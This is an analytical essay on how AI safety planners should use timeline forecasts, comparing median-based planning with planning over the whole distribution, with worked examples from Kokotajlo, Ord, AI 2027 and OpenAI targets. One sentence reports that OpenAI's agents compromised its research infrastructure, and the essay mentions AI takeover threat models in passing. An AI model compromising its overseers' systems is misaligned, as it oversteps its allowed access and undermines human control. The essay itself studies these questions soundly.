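# Planning safety research around median AI timeline estimates

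## What a timeline forecast says and what its median leaves out

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. Researchers want to finish much of this work before AI becomes capable enough to change civilisation, but nobody can say when that will happen. Forecasters try to narrow the uncertainty with AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. People who fund, direct or do safety research use these estimates to decide what to work on, whom to train and how long a project can take.

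Safety planners try to prepare for transformative AI before it arrives. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. A careful forecast of its arrival is a timeline distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date, often over several decades. Planners tend to reduce that distribution to a single date, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely.

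### The milestone

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster defines the event it predicts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score that prediction a year later. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about the AI company Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" and tries to restate it in a form that events could prove wrong.

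Other forecasters do define their terms, but they use different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland used two. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a far higher bar. Some forecasts from 2023 used a third milestone, AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs.

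None of these is quite the event that a safety plan has to precede. A capability can exist for years before it changes how most people work. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the gap is under ten years. The critical moment for safety could also come well before wide use. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi lists several things that "timelines" can measure, including the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point is close to the real deadline, but it is very hard to observe.

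Choosing a milestone involves a trade-off. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a loose definition of transformative AI because it stays close to the deadline that planners care about. With a precise milestone, such as the threshold of 99% of remote jobs, planners need a second forecast of how it relates to that deadline. They may also end up arguing about the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for reasons of legal responsibility. But with a loose definition, forecasters may disagree for years about whether AI has already met it.

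The wording of a question can change the median forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines doing all tasks and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations (Wesney 2026, in *Futures of Intelligence*). The two descriptions are close to equivalent, since an occupation consists of tasks. The gap of nearly seventy years suggests that the respondents did not hold very firm views about either.

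### One forecast in detail

Kokotajlo is one of the best-known proponents of early dates, and he publishes his whole probability distribution. In early 2026, he forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The numbers are now out of date, but the distribution has the same shape as most AI forecasts.

The distribution peaks in 2028, which is the mode, or single most likely arrival date. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so the mode is not the date by which he expected the event. Readers have also confused the two in the scenario *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

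A forecast's nth percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives an n% chance of arrival, and the median is the 50th percentile. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was 2027, his median was 2030, and his 90th percentile was somewhere after 2050. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is his 80% interval, with a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 10% chance after it. His median was about three years after the interval's start and more than twenty years before its end, so the distribution was right-skewed, with a longer tail of late dates than of early ones.

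Skew pulls the mean away from the median. The mean is the probability-weighted average of the arrival dates, and Kokotajlo's figures for US presidential terms allow a rough estimate of it. He gave 28% to arrival before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after that and 24% to anything later. If arrivals in those four groups average 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2050, the mean is about 2035, five years after the median. If the last group averages 2070 instead, the mean moves to 2040 and the median stays the same. If a forecaster thinks the milestone might never arrive, the mean has no finite value, though the median usually still exists.

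For planning, the most useful way to read the same numbers is often the survival probability, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. It is S(t) = 1 − F(t), where F(t) is the probability of arrival by date t. On Kokotajlo's figures (treating his milestone as the deadline), it was 72% for January 2029, 37% for January 2033 and 24% for January 2037. A plan built only on his 2030 median would leave out the 24% chance that the milestone had still not been reached seven years later.

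### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Ord's own forecast has the same shape but is more spread out. His milestone is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years out. He gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives in the next five years.

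*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, gives separate distributions from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) for the arrival of the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project explained that these forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, which earlier updates had left unclear. Anyone who thinks a deliberate slowdown is possible therefore has reason to shift these dates later before planning with them.

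The latest dates come from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

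Both dates are conditional, and people who quote them often drop the condition. The institute asked panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then in what year this will happen, if it does. The median expert put the chance at 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance of agreement by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of roughly 40% by that year. The unconditional chance then reaches 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because medians across a panel do not strictly multiply. The panel could also agree well after the capability itself exists.

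| Forecaster, 2026 | Milestone | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 (10%) | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 (90%) |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder | Jan 2027 (10%) | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 (90%) |
| Lifland, August | Automated Coder | Jun 2027 (10%) | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 (90%) |
| Kokotajlo, early in the year | AI matching top experts | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | after 2050 (90%) |
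| Astral Codex Ten, June | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2045 (75%) |
| Ord | Transformative AI | about 2029 (10%) | 2038 | about 2126 (90%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | AGI, if most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

The three August rows show how much a median can leave out, even when the milestone and the condition are the same. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are 26 months apart, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart.

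Those August dates soon changed. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo had put that chance well under 30%. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown and come from forecasters with some of the earliest dates in the field, yet they still leave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will not have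 arrived by the start of 2028.

Not everyone moved so far. Zvi puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. This is a serious objection to forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, but a weaker one to the November update, which rests mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, a company on which Naam has little data. The expert panel answered before any of this evidence appeared. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts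 had.

Most of the spread in AGI timelines looks like real disagreement about the pace of progress, rather than a matter of definitions. Wesney attributes the variation in public timelines almost entirely to people conflating different levels of capability, but the 2026 figures don't support that. The panel's AGI has to beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of tasks, which is in most respects an easier test than matching top experts at virtually everything. Yet the panel's median is two decades later than the one Kokotajlo gave for the harder milestone. The cost limit and the need for agreement account for some of the difference, but it is hard to see them accounting for twenty years.

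### What a plan has to schedule

Safety organisations divide their effort between direct work, which is research meant to solve safety problems now, and capacity building, which means training people, founding organisations and saving money so that more research can happen later. The two compete for the same resources. For example, a senior researcher who spends 2027 supervising newcomers gets less of their own research done that year. Scheduling the two means deciding how much goes to each in every year in which AI might not yet have arrived.

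Timelines matter because new research capacity takes time to produce results. For example, a training programme might start in 2027 and produce independent researchers from January 2033. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave these researchers a 37% chance of having any time to work before AI matched top experts, and a 24% chance of having at least four years. Ord's forecast puts the chance of having any time above 50%, and the expert panel's puts it above 75%, though each forecast refers to a different milestone.

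A median-based plan is the plan that would be best if AI were certain to arrive at the median date. Such a plan gives the training programme no value if the median is 2030, since its graduates would come three years too late, but counts on five full years of their work if the median is 2038. A distribution-based plan has the best average result over all arrival dates, weighted by probability, so in both cases it would count the graduates' work at less than full value. A planner may also weight arrival dates by leverage, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time.

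The best schedule also depends on how marginal value, the amount one more unit of work adds to the chance of a good outcome, changes as work accumulates. Returns are concave when each unit adds less than the one before, and convex when each adds more. Proofreading has concave returns if each reading catches half of the remaining errors. In a manuscript with 100 typing errors, the first reading removes 50, the second 25 and the third 12 or 13. Savings have convex returns over time if the interest stays in the account. At 5% interest, £1,000 earns £50 in its first year, about £78 in its tenth and about £126 in its twentieth.

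Safety work could follow either pattern, and a project can shift from one to the other. A new research group may produce little in its first year while people learn to work together, then more each year as they build on their results, then less once they have used up their best ideas.

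## The case for planning to one date

Some planners schedule safety work as if they knew when transformative AI would arrive. They pick a year, usually the median of a forecast they trust, and count back from it to decide whether there is still time for a PhD, a new organisation or a slow line of research. There are better arguments for this practice than critics suggest when they treat it as a simple mistake, as they tend to do, although most of these arguments support agreeing on some date rather than on the median in particular.

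### How common the practice is

Most of the evidence that people plan this way consists of complaints. In one online debate about the value of AI forecasting, a campaigner for a pause in AI development described people who drop projects that might not reach full effect until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and usually worse. They seemed to think that work finished after the median date would count for nothing. An opponent found forecasts far more useful than the campaigner did, but agreed that people plan too much around a median year. The habit probably exists, since both sides report it, but these are still two people's impressions of their own community.

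Careers advice also hints that some people plan around one date. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* warns readers against treating a median as a single point, probably because some people do. It cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of July 2027, on which forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive during 2027. A worked example about a policy degree starts by counting the working years left before one date, and only then brings in a distribution. But plenty of advice avoids the median. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein gives scientists a range of two to five years to contribute, and a recent careers interview set out three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades.

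People who plan to one date don't always choose the median. One forum writer argued for aiming for a much earlier date, because research tends to overrun and AI could come early. In the writer's made-up example, the median is 2050 and the planned date for solving alignment (making AI reliably pursue what people intend) is 2026. Delays then push the actual finish to 2036, the 10th percentile of the made-up forecast. Another writer planned around the median AI arrival date across only those futures in which humanity survives. That date is later, because survival probably depends on someone delaying AI.

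There seems to be no survey of how safety organisations or their funders set their schedules. From the evidence, I think individuals often count the years to a median timeline estimate when they choose careers and projects, and that nobody knows how many organisations do the same.

### Target dates at OpenAI

AI companies also publish dates, which readers can easily mistake for forecasts. A median is a claim about probability, whereas a target date is when an organisation intends to finish something and a scenario date is when the writers of a story place an event. A company can set a target it expects to miss, and writers can have good reason to set a story in a year they think unlikely.

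OpenAI set the best-known target in safety research in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), when it gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. It also promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The company said only that superintelligence could arrive this decade, which is a much weaker claim than a 50% chance by mid-2027.

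Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever, explained the choice to Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He wanted a goal that was ambitious but achievable, and that would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. Four years was also a period his team could realistically plan for. Working backwards from the deadline, he planned that after two years the team would know which techniques could make an automated alignment researcher trustworthy, after three it would have mostly finished building one, and in the last year it would put that system to work on superintelligence. Leike recognised that the team would have more time if AI progress was slow and would have to change the plan if it was fast.

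The plan never got a proper test. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, after Sutskever and Leike had both left. The disbanding shows how briefly a company's commitment can last, but it provides almost no evidence about whether four years was a good deadline.

OpenAI's current target for a true automated AI researcher is March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this internal goal in October 2025, along with one for an automated research intern by September 2026, and admitted that the company might fail completely. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes him as saying he would rather pursue and define this goal than look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. That is reasonable, because undefined milestones cause a lot of confusion. But the goal's meaning has changed. By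 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote only, in *Built for broad benefit*, that AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, together with human researchers.

The company reached the earlier goal on time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI kept the March 2028 target even though it had paused some training for two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure.

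March 2028 is a target rather than OpenAI's median estimate, since none of these statements gives a probability. The company's median could be later if it sets ambitious targets, or earlier if it left itself some slack. A safety team inside OpenAI still has a good reason to plan around the date, because managers will presumably assign people and computing power with it in mind.

### A scenario set in 2027

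The 2027 date in the scenario *AI 2027* began as a median and ended up closer to a mode. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* dates the first draft to January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 for about a year. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because of a forecasting argument that Lifland and a colleague were developing. Lifland's median at publication was 2031.

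The team considered moving the story by a year and decided against it. Lifland told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they could easily adjust the figures for computing power, but that changing the date of superhuman AI would have meant a great deal of rewriting. At the launch, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it would be "annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also quotes a front-page footnote in which the team said the scenario showed "something like our mode".

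Many readers missed the footnote. Newspapers reported that the authors had been confident of 2027, and some later compared the scenario's modal year with Kokotajlo's newer median, as the AI Futures Project complained. That comparison made his estimate seem to have shifted about a year more than it had. Other critics thought a year in the title would damage the field's credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully. As Ord points out, academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people hear it as the moment when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

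The authors argue that a scenario only has to be plausible, as long as its writers are honest about the date. Lifland thought any year between about the 15th and 85th percentiles would be acceptable if the writers were open about it. Others argued that people who see a serious risk should warn about an early date even when they think it less than 50% likely. Kokotajlo has some regrets about the title, though. Looking back at the options the team voted on, he thought only one of his own favourites would have been better, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which has no year.

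I find the defence convincing for a scenario and much less so for a plan.

A story that takes the most likely step at each point can still be unlikely overall. Lifland gave Filan the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. In each month the event most likely won't happen, but the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Delays work the same way. One defender of the scenario compared it to a project that takes four months when written out step by step, but six months as a best estimate, because the steps leave out whatever goes wrong. Scenario dates built this way will tend to fall before the median.

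### What a shared date makes possible

The best argument for planning to a single date is that safety research often needs several pieces at once. In OpenAI's 2023 plan, some researchers had to find ways for AI to help people judge difficult work, while others searched for problems inside the models. The company would then test these methods by checking that they caught models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned. That test cannot happen until the methods exist, so if one group works towards 2026 and another towards 2032, the faster group may wait six years to learn whether its work was useful.

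A date also lets people rehearse. The *AI 2027* team has run more than 30 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. Each exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. This would be hard to play without a date, because the year determines who is president, which companies lead and how far behind China is.

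A single year is also easy to explain. A forum member told friends "between 2030 and 2040", and most of them thought it hopelessly vague. The advantage is small, though, because two dates are not much harder to remember than one. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

Finally, a team can revise its date. Lifland and colleagues intend to update their forecasts regularly, and their August update changed the dates only slightly, so a team following them would have had little to do. But Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025, and Kokotajlo's moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between April 2025 and January 2026. A team can change a number in a planning document that often, but it can't keep changing the length of a PhD programme, so how much revision helps depends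 on what the team has already committed. Even the scenario kept its original year when the median moved, because changing it was too much work.

All of these benefits come from agreeing on a date. Teams could coordinate, rehearse and revise just as well around the 10th percentile, or around a target that nobody regards as a forecast. Choosing the median needs a separate justification, which has to come from the harm done by planning for a date that turns out to be too early or too late.

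### When one number is enough

Suppose a planner must choose a single date d by which everything will be ready, and AI arrives at an unknown date T. If the harm from an error is proportional to its length in years, the planner wants to minimise the expected absolute error, E|T − d|. Moving d one year later adds about a year of error if AI arrives before d, which has probability F(d), and removes about a year if AI arrives after d, which has probability 1 − F(d). These effects balance when F(d) = ½, so the best date is the median of T.

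This argument holds only if each year of being ready too early is as bad as each year of being ready too late. If each year late causes a loss of *a* and each year early causes a loss of *b*, the best date *d* satisfies F(d) = b/(a + b). The best date is therefore the 10th percentile if a year late is nine times as bad as a year early, and the 90th if the reverse is true.

If the loss from planning to the wrong date grows with the square of the error, the best date is the mean. The economists Herbert Simon, in 1956, and Henri Theil, in 1957, proved a more general version, now called certainty equivalence. It applies to a series of decisions, such as how much a factory should produce each month before it knows its orders. If the objective is quadratic, outcomes respond linearly to decisions, and the uncertainty enters as an added amount that the decisions don't affect, then the best decision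 today is the one that would be best if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its mean. This holds because the slope of a quadratic is a straight line, and the average of a straight-line function depends only on the average of its input.

These rules can produce very different results for the same forecast. The table applies them to Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts.

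| Cost of an error | Best single date | Kokotajlo, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong year is equally bad | Mode | 2028 |
| Each year late costs nine times as much as each year early | 10th percentile | 2027 |
| Each year late costs the same as each year early | Median | 2030 |
| Each year early costs nine times as much as each year late | 90th percentile | after 2050 |
| Cost grows with the square of the error | Mean | roughly 2035 to 2040 |

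### Whether safety work meets the conditions

For a safety method that has to work before AI arrives, it is hard to argue that finishing a year early is as bad as finishing a year late. If the method is early, researchers have lost some efficiency, perhaps because they had to develop it on weaker models. Leike told Filan that his team had tried to use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, for alignment research and found it not very useful. If the method is late, it may have missed the only time it was needed. The best single date for this kind of work is therefore probably earlier than the median.

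The harm from finishing late may not grow steadily with the delay either. If AI's arrival makes unfinished work useless, finishing one year late is as bad as finishing ten years late. A team deciding whether to spend another year improving its method should then compare the expected improvement with the chance that AI arrives during that year, neither of which can be worked out from the median.

For other work, being ready too early does more harm than being ready too late. An organisation that spends its savings and exhausts its staff to be ready for 2030 would, if AI arrived in 2045, have nothing left for the fifteen years when its help might have counted most. One that paced itself for 2040 would be only half-prepared if AI arrived in 2030, but it might still be of some use. Planners doing this kind of work should aim for a date later than the median.

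The quadratic condition fits even less well. A factory's orders add to or subtract from its stock, and the factory can correct a shortage the next month. AI's arrival date determines when safety work stops counting, and later research cannot make up for missing it. A quadratic cost would also make going from 40 to 41 years too early far more serious than going from one year late to two, which is the opposite of most safety planners' priorities. Where the condition does hold, it supports planning to the mean. It supports planning to the median only if the two are equal, as they are in a symmetric forecast, and AI forecasts are rarely symmetric.

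Some decisions need only one date. If a company expects to release a model within a few months, the team testing it can plan for the middle of that window, because the whole range is short compared with the work. Other decisions are the same at every plausible date. The campaigner for a pause argued that the case for pausing barely changes when forecasts change, and anyone who accepts this can use whatever date is convenient.

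The median is also enough for choosing between two options with equal stakes. Suppose a funder can pay for either a project that helps only if AI arrives before January 2033 or one that helps equally but only if AI arrives later. The funder needs to know only whether the median falls before or after that date. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had a median of 2030 and gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033, so the early project was the better choice. But if the later project would do three times as much good, its expected value would be 3 × 0.37 = 1.11, against 0.63 for the early one, and the funder should choose the later project even though the median hasn't changed.

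## The case for planning over the whole range of dates

The funder with two projects multiplied each project's value by the chance that AI would arrive when that project could help. Planners can do the same for any project and any finish date if they keep the whole distribution, not just its median. Ord (2026) makes a detailed case for this in *Broad Timelines*, an essay in the newsletter of the research group Forethought. He thinks most people should put serious weight both on arrival within a few years and on arrival decades from now, and stop arguing over whether timelines are short or long.

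### Why the forecast should be wide

Ord starts from the disagreement among people who know the field well. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow forecast around one of these dates must think it very unlikely that the other man understands the question better. Ord points out that when two people are equally informed, the other one understands it better about half the time.

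He also argues that many forecasters already hold wide distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves had the same right-skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Epoch AI summarised the leading estimates that year, and each had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide.

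Ord suggests that mixing the three forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice for a planner. To mix forecasts, the planner takes each one's probability that the AI system has not arrived by a given date and averages them, repeating this for every date. The August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues show how this differs from averaging medians. Lifland gave a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would not have arrived by January 2030, Halstead gave 40% and Kokotajlo gave a little over 10%, which averages to about a third. The average of their three medians falls around the end of 2028, so a planner who used it would conclude that anything finished in January 2030 comes too late.

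The argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the people disagreeing have better records than others. Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This is a reason to give early forecasts more than equal weight in the mixture, though 18 months of fast progress can't test a forecast for 2045. One forecaster, who gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years, replied to Ord that deferring to other experts made little difference. It moved the median later but also raised the chance of very early arrival.

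METR's November report on Anthropic has shifted many forecasts earlier without ending the disagreement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. But the magazine reports that even among people who fear AI takeover, most expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. The OpenAI data that Naam cites also point to slower progress. A planner who isn't sure whom to believe still needs a wide distribution, though probably an earlier one than in March.

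### Betting on the likeliest presidential term

To show what a single date leaves out, Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Someone who prepares only for the next term, because it is the most likely, has a 65% chance of being wrong, made up of a 28% chance that AI arrives before the preparations are ready and a 37% chance that it arrives after the term they were designed for. The median of 2030 falls in that term, so someone planning around the median makes much the same bet.

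Which period is most likely depends on how the planner divides the calendar. Kokotajlo's single most likely year was 2028, which falls in the current term, but the next term as a whole was more likely.

This matters because the terms call for different work. According to the Forethought essay, if transformative AI arrived in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a burst bubble might have wiped out some of those companies, and China might have spent 13 years building its own chip industry in response to American export controls. High unemployment might also have changed what voters will accept. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said that a European AI project would be pointless if AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to build if it were ten.

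In its first quarterly update of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for the same milestone earlier by about a year and a half. That put Kokotajlo's median between mid-2028 and mid-2029, and probably made the current term, which runs until January 2029, more likely than the next one. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, were earlier still. By Kokotajlo's estimates, anyone who spent 2026 preparing only for the next term would have wasted much of the year.

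### A falling curve instead of a step

Suppose a project does an amount of good V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and none if it finishes later. If it finishes at date t, its expected value is V × S(t), where S(t) is the probability that transformative AI has not arrived by t. A planner who treats the median date m as certain replaces S(t) with a step function that falls from 1 to 0 at m, and so counts projects that finish before m at full value and later ones at zero.

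The table compares the two methods using Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. Its last column shows how much more good a later project must do, if it finishes in time, to be worth as much as one that finishes in January 2029.

| Finish date | Weight from survival probability | Weight from a 2030 median | Good needed to match a January 2029 project |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 100% | the same |
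| January 2033 | 37% | 0% | 1.9 times as much |
| January 2037 | 24% | 0% | 3 times as much |

Planning to the median is most misleading for projects that would finish close to it. The planner gives full value to a project that finishes a month before the median, even though it has almost a 50% chance of coming too late. A project that finishes a month after the median is almost as likely to be useful, but the planner gives it no value. The planner will therefore choose the earlier project even if the later one would do twice as much good and so has nearly twice the expected value.

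The errors are smaller further from the median. At the 10th percentile, the step counts 90% of a project's full value as 100%, which overrates the project by about a ninth. At the 90th percentile, it counts 10% of the full value as zero.

These errors make people too patient about projects due before the median, because treating the median as a cutoff makes finishing in 2027 look as safe as finishing in 2029. They also make people too impatient about projects that might finish after it, since a delay of a few months past the median can seem to destroy all of a project's value.

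Treating the median as a hard deadline also makes plans unstable. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, after only three months. With the median as the deadline, a project due to finish in early 2029 would have gone from full value to none. But its chance of finishing before the milestone had only fallen from somewhat above 50% to somewhat below, which would seldom justify cancelling it.

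For work that does some good every year, the expected number of useful years is the sum of the survival probabilities for each year it runs, or the area under the survival curve. Graduates of the training programme start independent research in January 2033. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, the chance that AI has not arrived is 37% at that point, 24% four years later and at least 10% in 2050. If it falls in straight lines between those dates, each graduate can expect nearly three and a half useful years before 2050.

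The formula leaves out any value that work may keep if it finishes late. Ord says only that transformative AI would probably disrupt such work significantly. If a fraction r of the value remains, the project is worth V × [S(t) + r(1 − S(t))]. If r is a quarter, a project with a 37% chance of finishing in time would be worth about 53% of its full value.

### A book that takes five years

Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might arrive before it could have any effect. After publishing it, he thought there was no time for another. He now believes he gave that argument too much weight. It takes about five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, and wait for it to be published and for readers to act on it. On his forecast, there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so a new book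 has 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having enough time.

A 20% loss is small compared with the usual differences between projects. Ord told Wiblin that the risk of early arrival might cut the expected value of a project lasting five years by a fifth, or even by half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternatives. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI overtook years of their work, even if doing that work had been the best decision available.

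The share of its value that a book keeps depends heavily on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, a book begun that spring and taking effect in 2031 would have kept between 37% and 50% of its value. Planning around Ord's median of 2038 would have overvalued the book by counting it in full, while planning around Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would have undervalued it by counting it for nothing. The book's prospects are worse on the November forecasts. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI matches top experts before 2028, a book begun now would have to be many times better than a quick alternative to be worth writing.

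The example also treats the book's effect as arriving all at once. Ord values *The Precipice* partly because people tell him it inspired them to work on the biggest risks, but such people need years to train and produce results. If a new book's readers needed another five years, the book's value should be weighted by the survival probability at ten years. That is about 60% on Ord's forecast, which doubles the loss.

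His other success stories have a similar limit. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which now has more than 10,000 members who give part of their income to charity. This shows how much a slow project can achieve in 17 years, but not how likely a new one is to have that long.

In the Forethought essay, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. That seems cautious given his own forecast, under which a five-year project has to do 1.25 times as much good as one with immediate results, and a ten-year project about 1.7 times as much. He thinks people's best options are often several times better than their second best. However, he also allows for the extra value of direct work while few people are doing it, which favours the quicker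 option.

### Guesses about the tails

One objection to planning this way is that nobody knows the tails of the distribution well. In Halstead's August forecast, for example, the model gave the Automated Coder almost a 90% chance of arriving by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and cut it to 80%, which doubled the chance of a later arrival from roughly 10% to 20%. He used his judgement to make this change, mainly to allow for factors that might be missing from the model.

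The probabilities given to early dates are no more reliable. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based distribution had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. The team concluded that its model had gone wrong somewhere, although events that unlikely do sometimes happen.

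Adjusting such models' forecasts by judgement doesn't reliably correct them either. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, Lifland moved his own median to 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

Using the median also involves a guess, because it assumes that the late tail is empty. A planner can make the decision depend less on such guesses. For a project whose benefit comes all at once when it finishes, only the total probability that AI arrives after that date matters, so it makes no difference whether AI then arrives in 2040 or 2140. The planner can also work out how low that probability would have to be to change the decision. A project that would do five times as much good as a quick and certain alternative is the better choice if the probability is above 20%.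 If most forecasts put it between 40% and 80%, the planner can choose the project without resolving the disagreement about the tail.

The guess sometimes determines the decision. If the same project finished in January 2035, the funder would reject it under Halstead's model but be indifferent under his adjusted figure. The objection is therefore strongest against work that would finish very far in the future, and against ongoing work whose value comes mostly from the late tail.

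### Vague milestones and vague answers

The curve also depends on how the milestone is worded, which still moves forecasts by decades. In the latest survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, from December 2024, the 50% dates were 2042 for machines doing every task and 2098 for the automation of every occupation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

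Ord answers with a comparison to hikers walking towards a mountain whose top is in cloud. They can't say exactly where the cloud begins, but knowing it lies ahead is enough reason to bring ropes. Once they reach the first mist, the idea of being inside the cloud becomes less useful.

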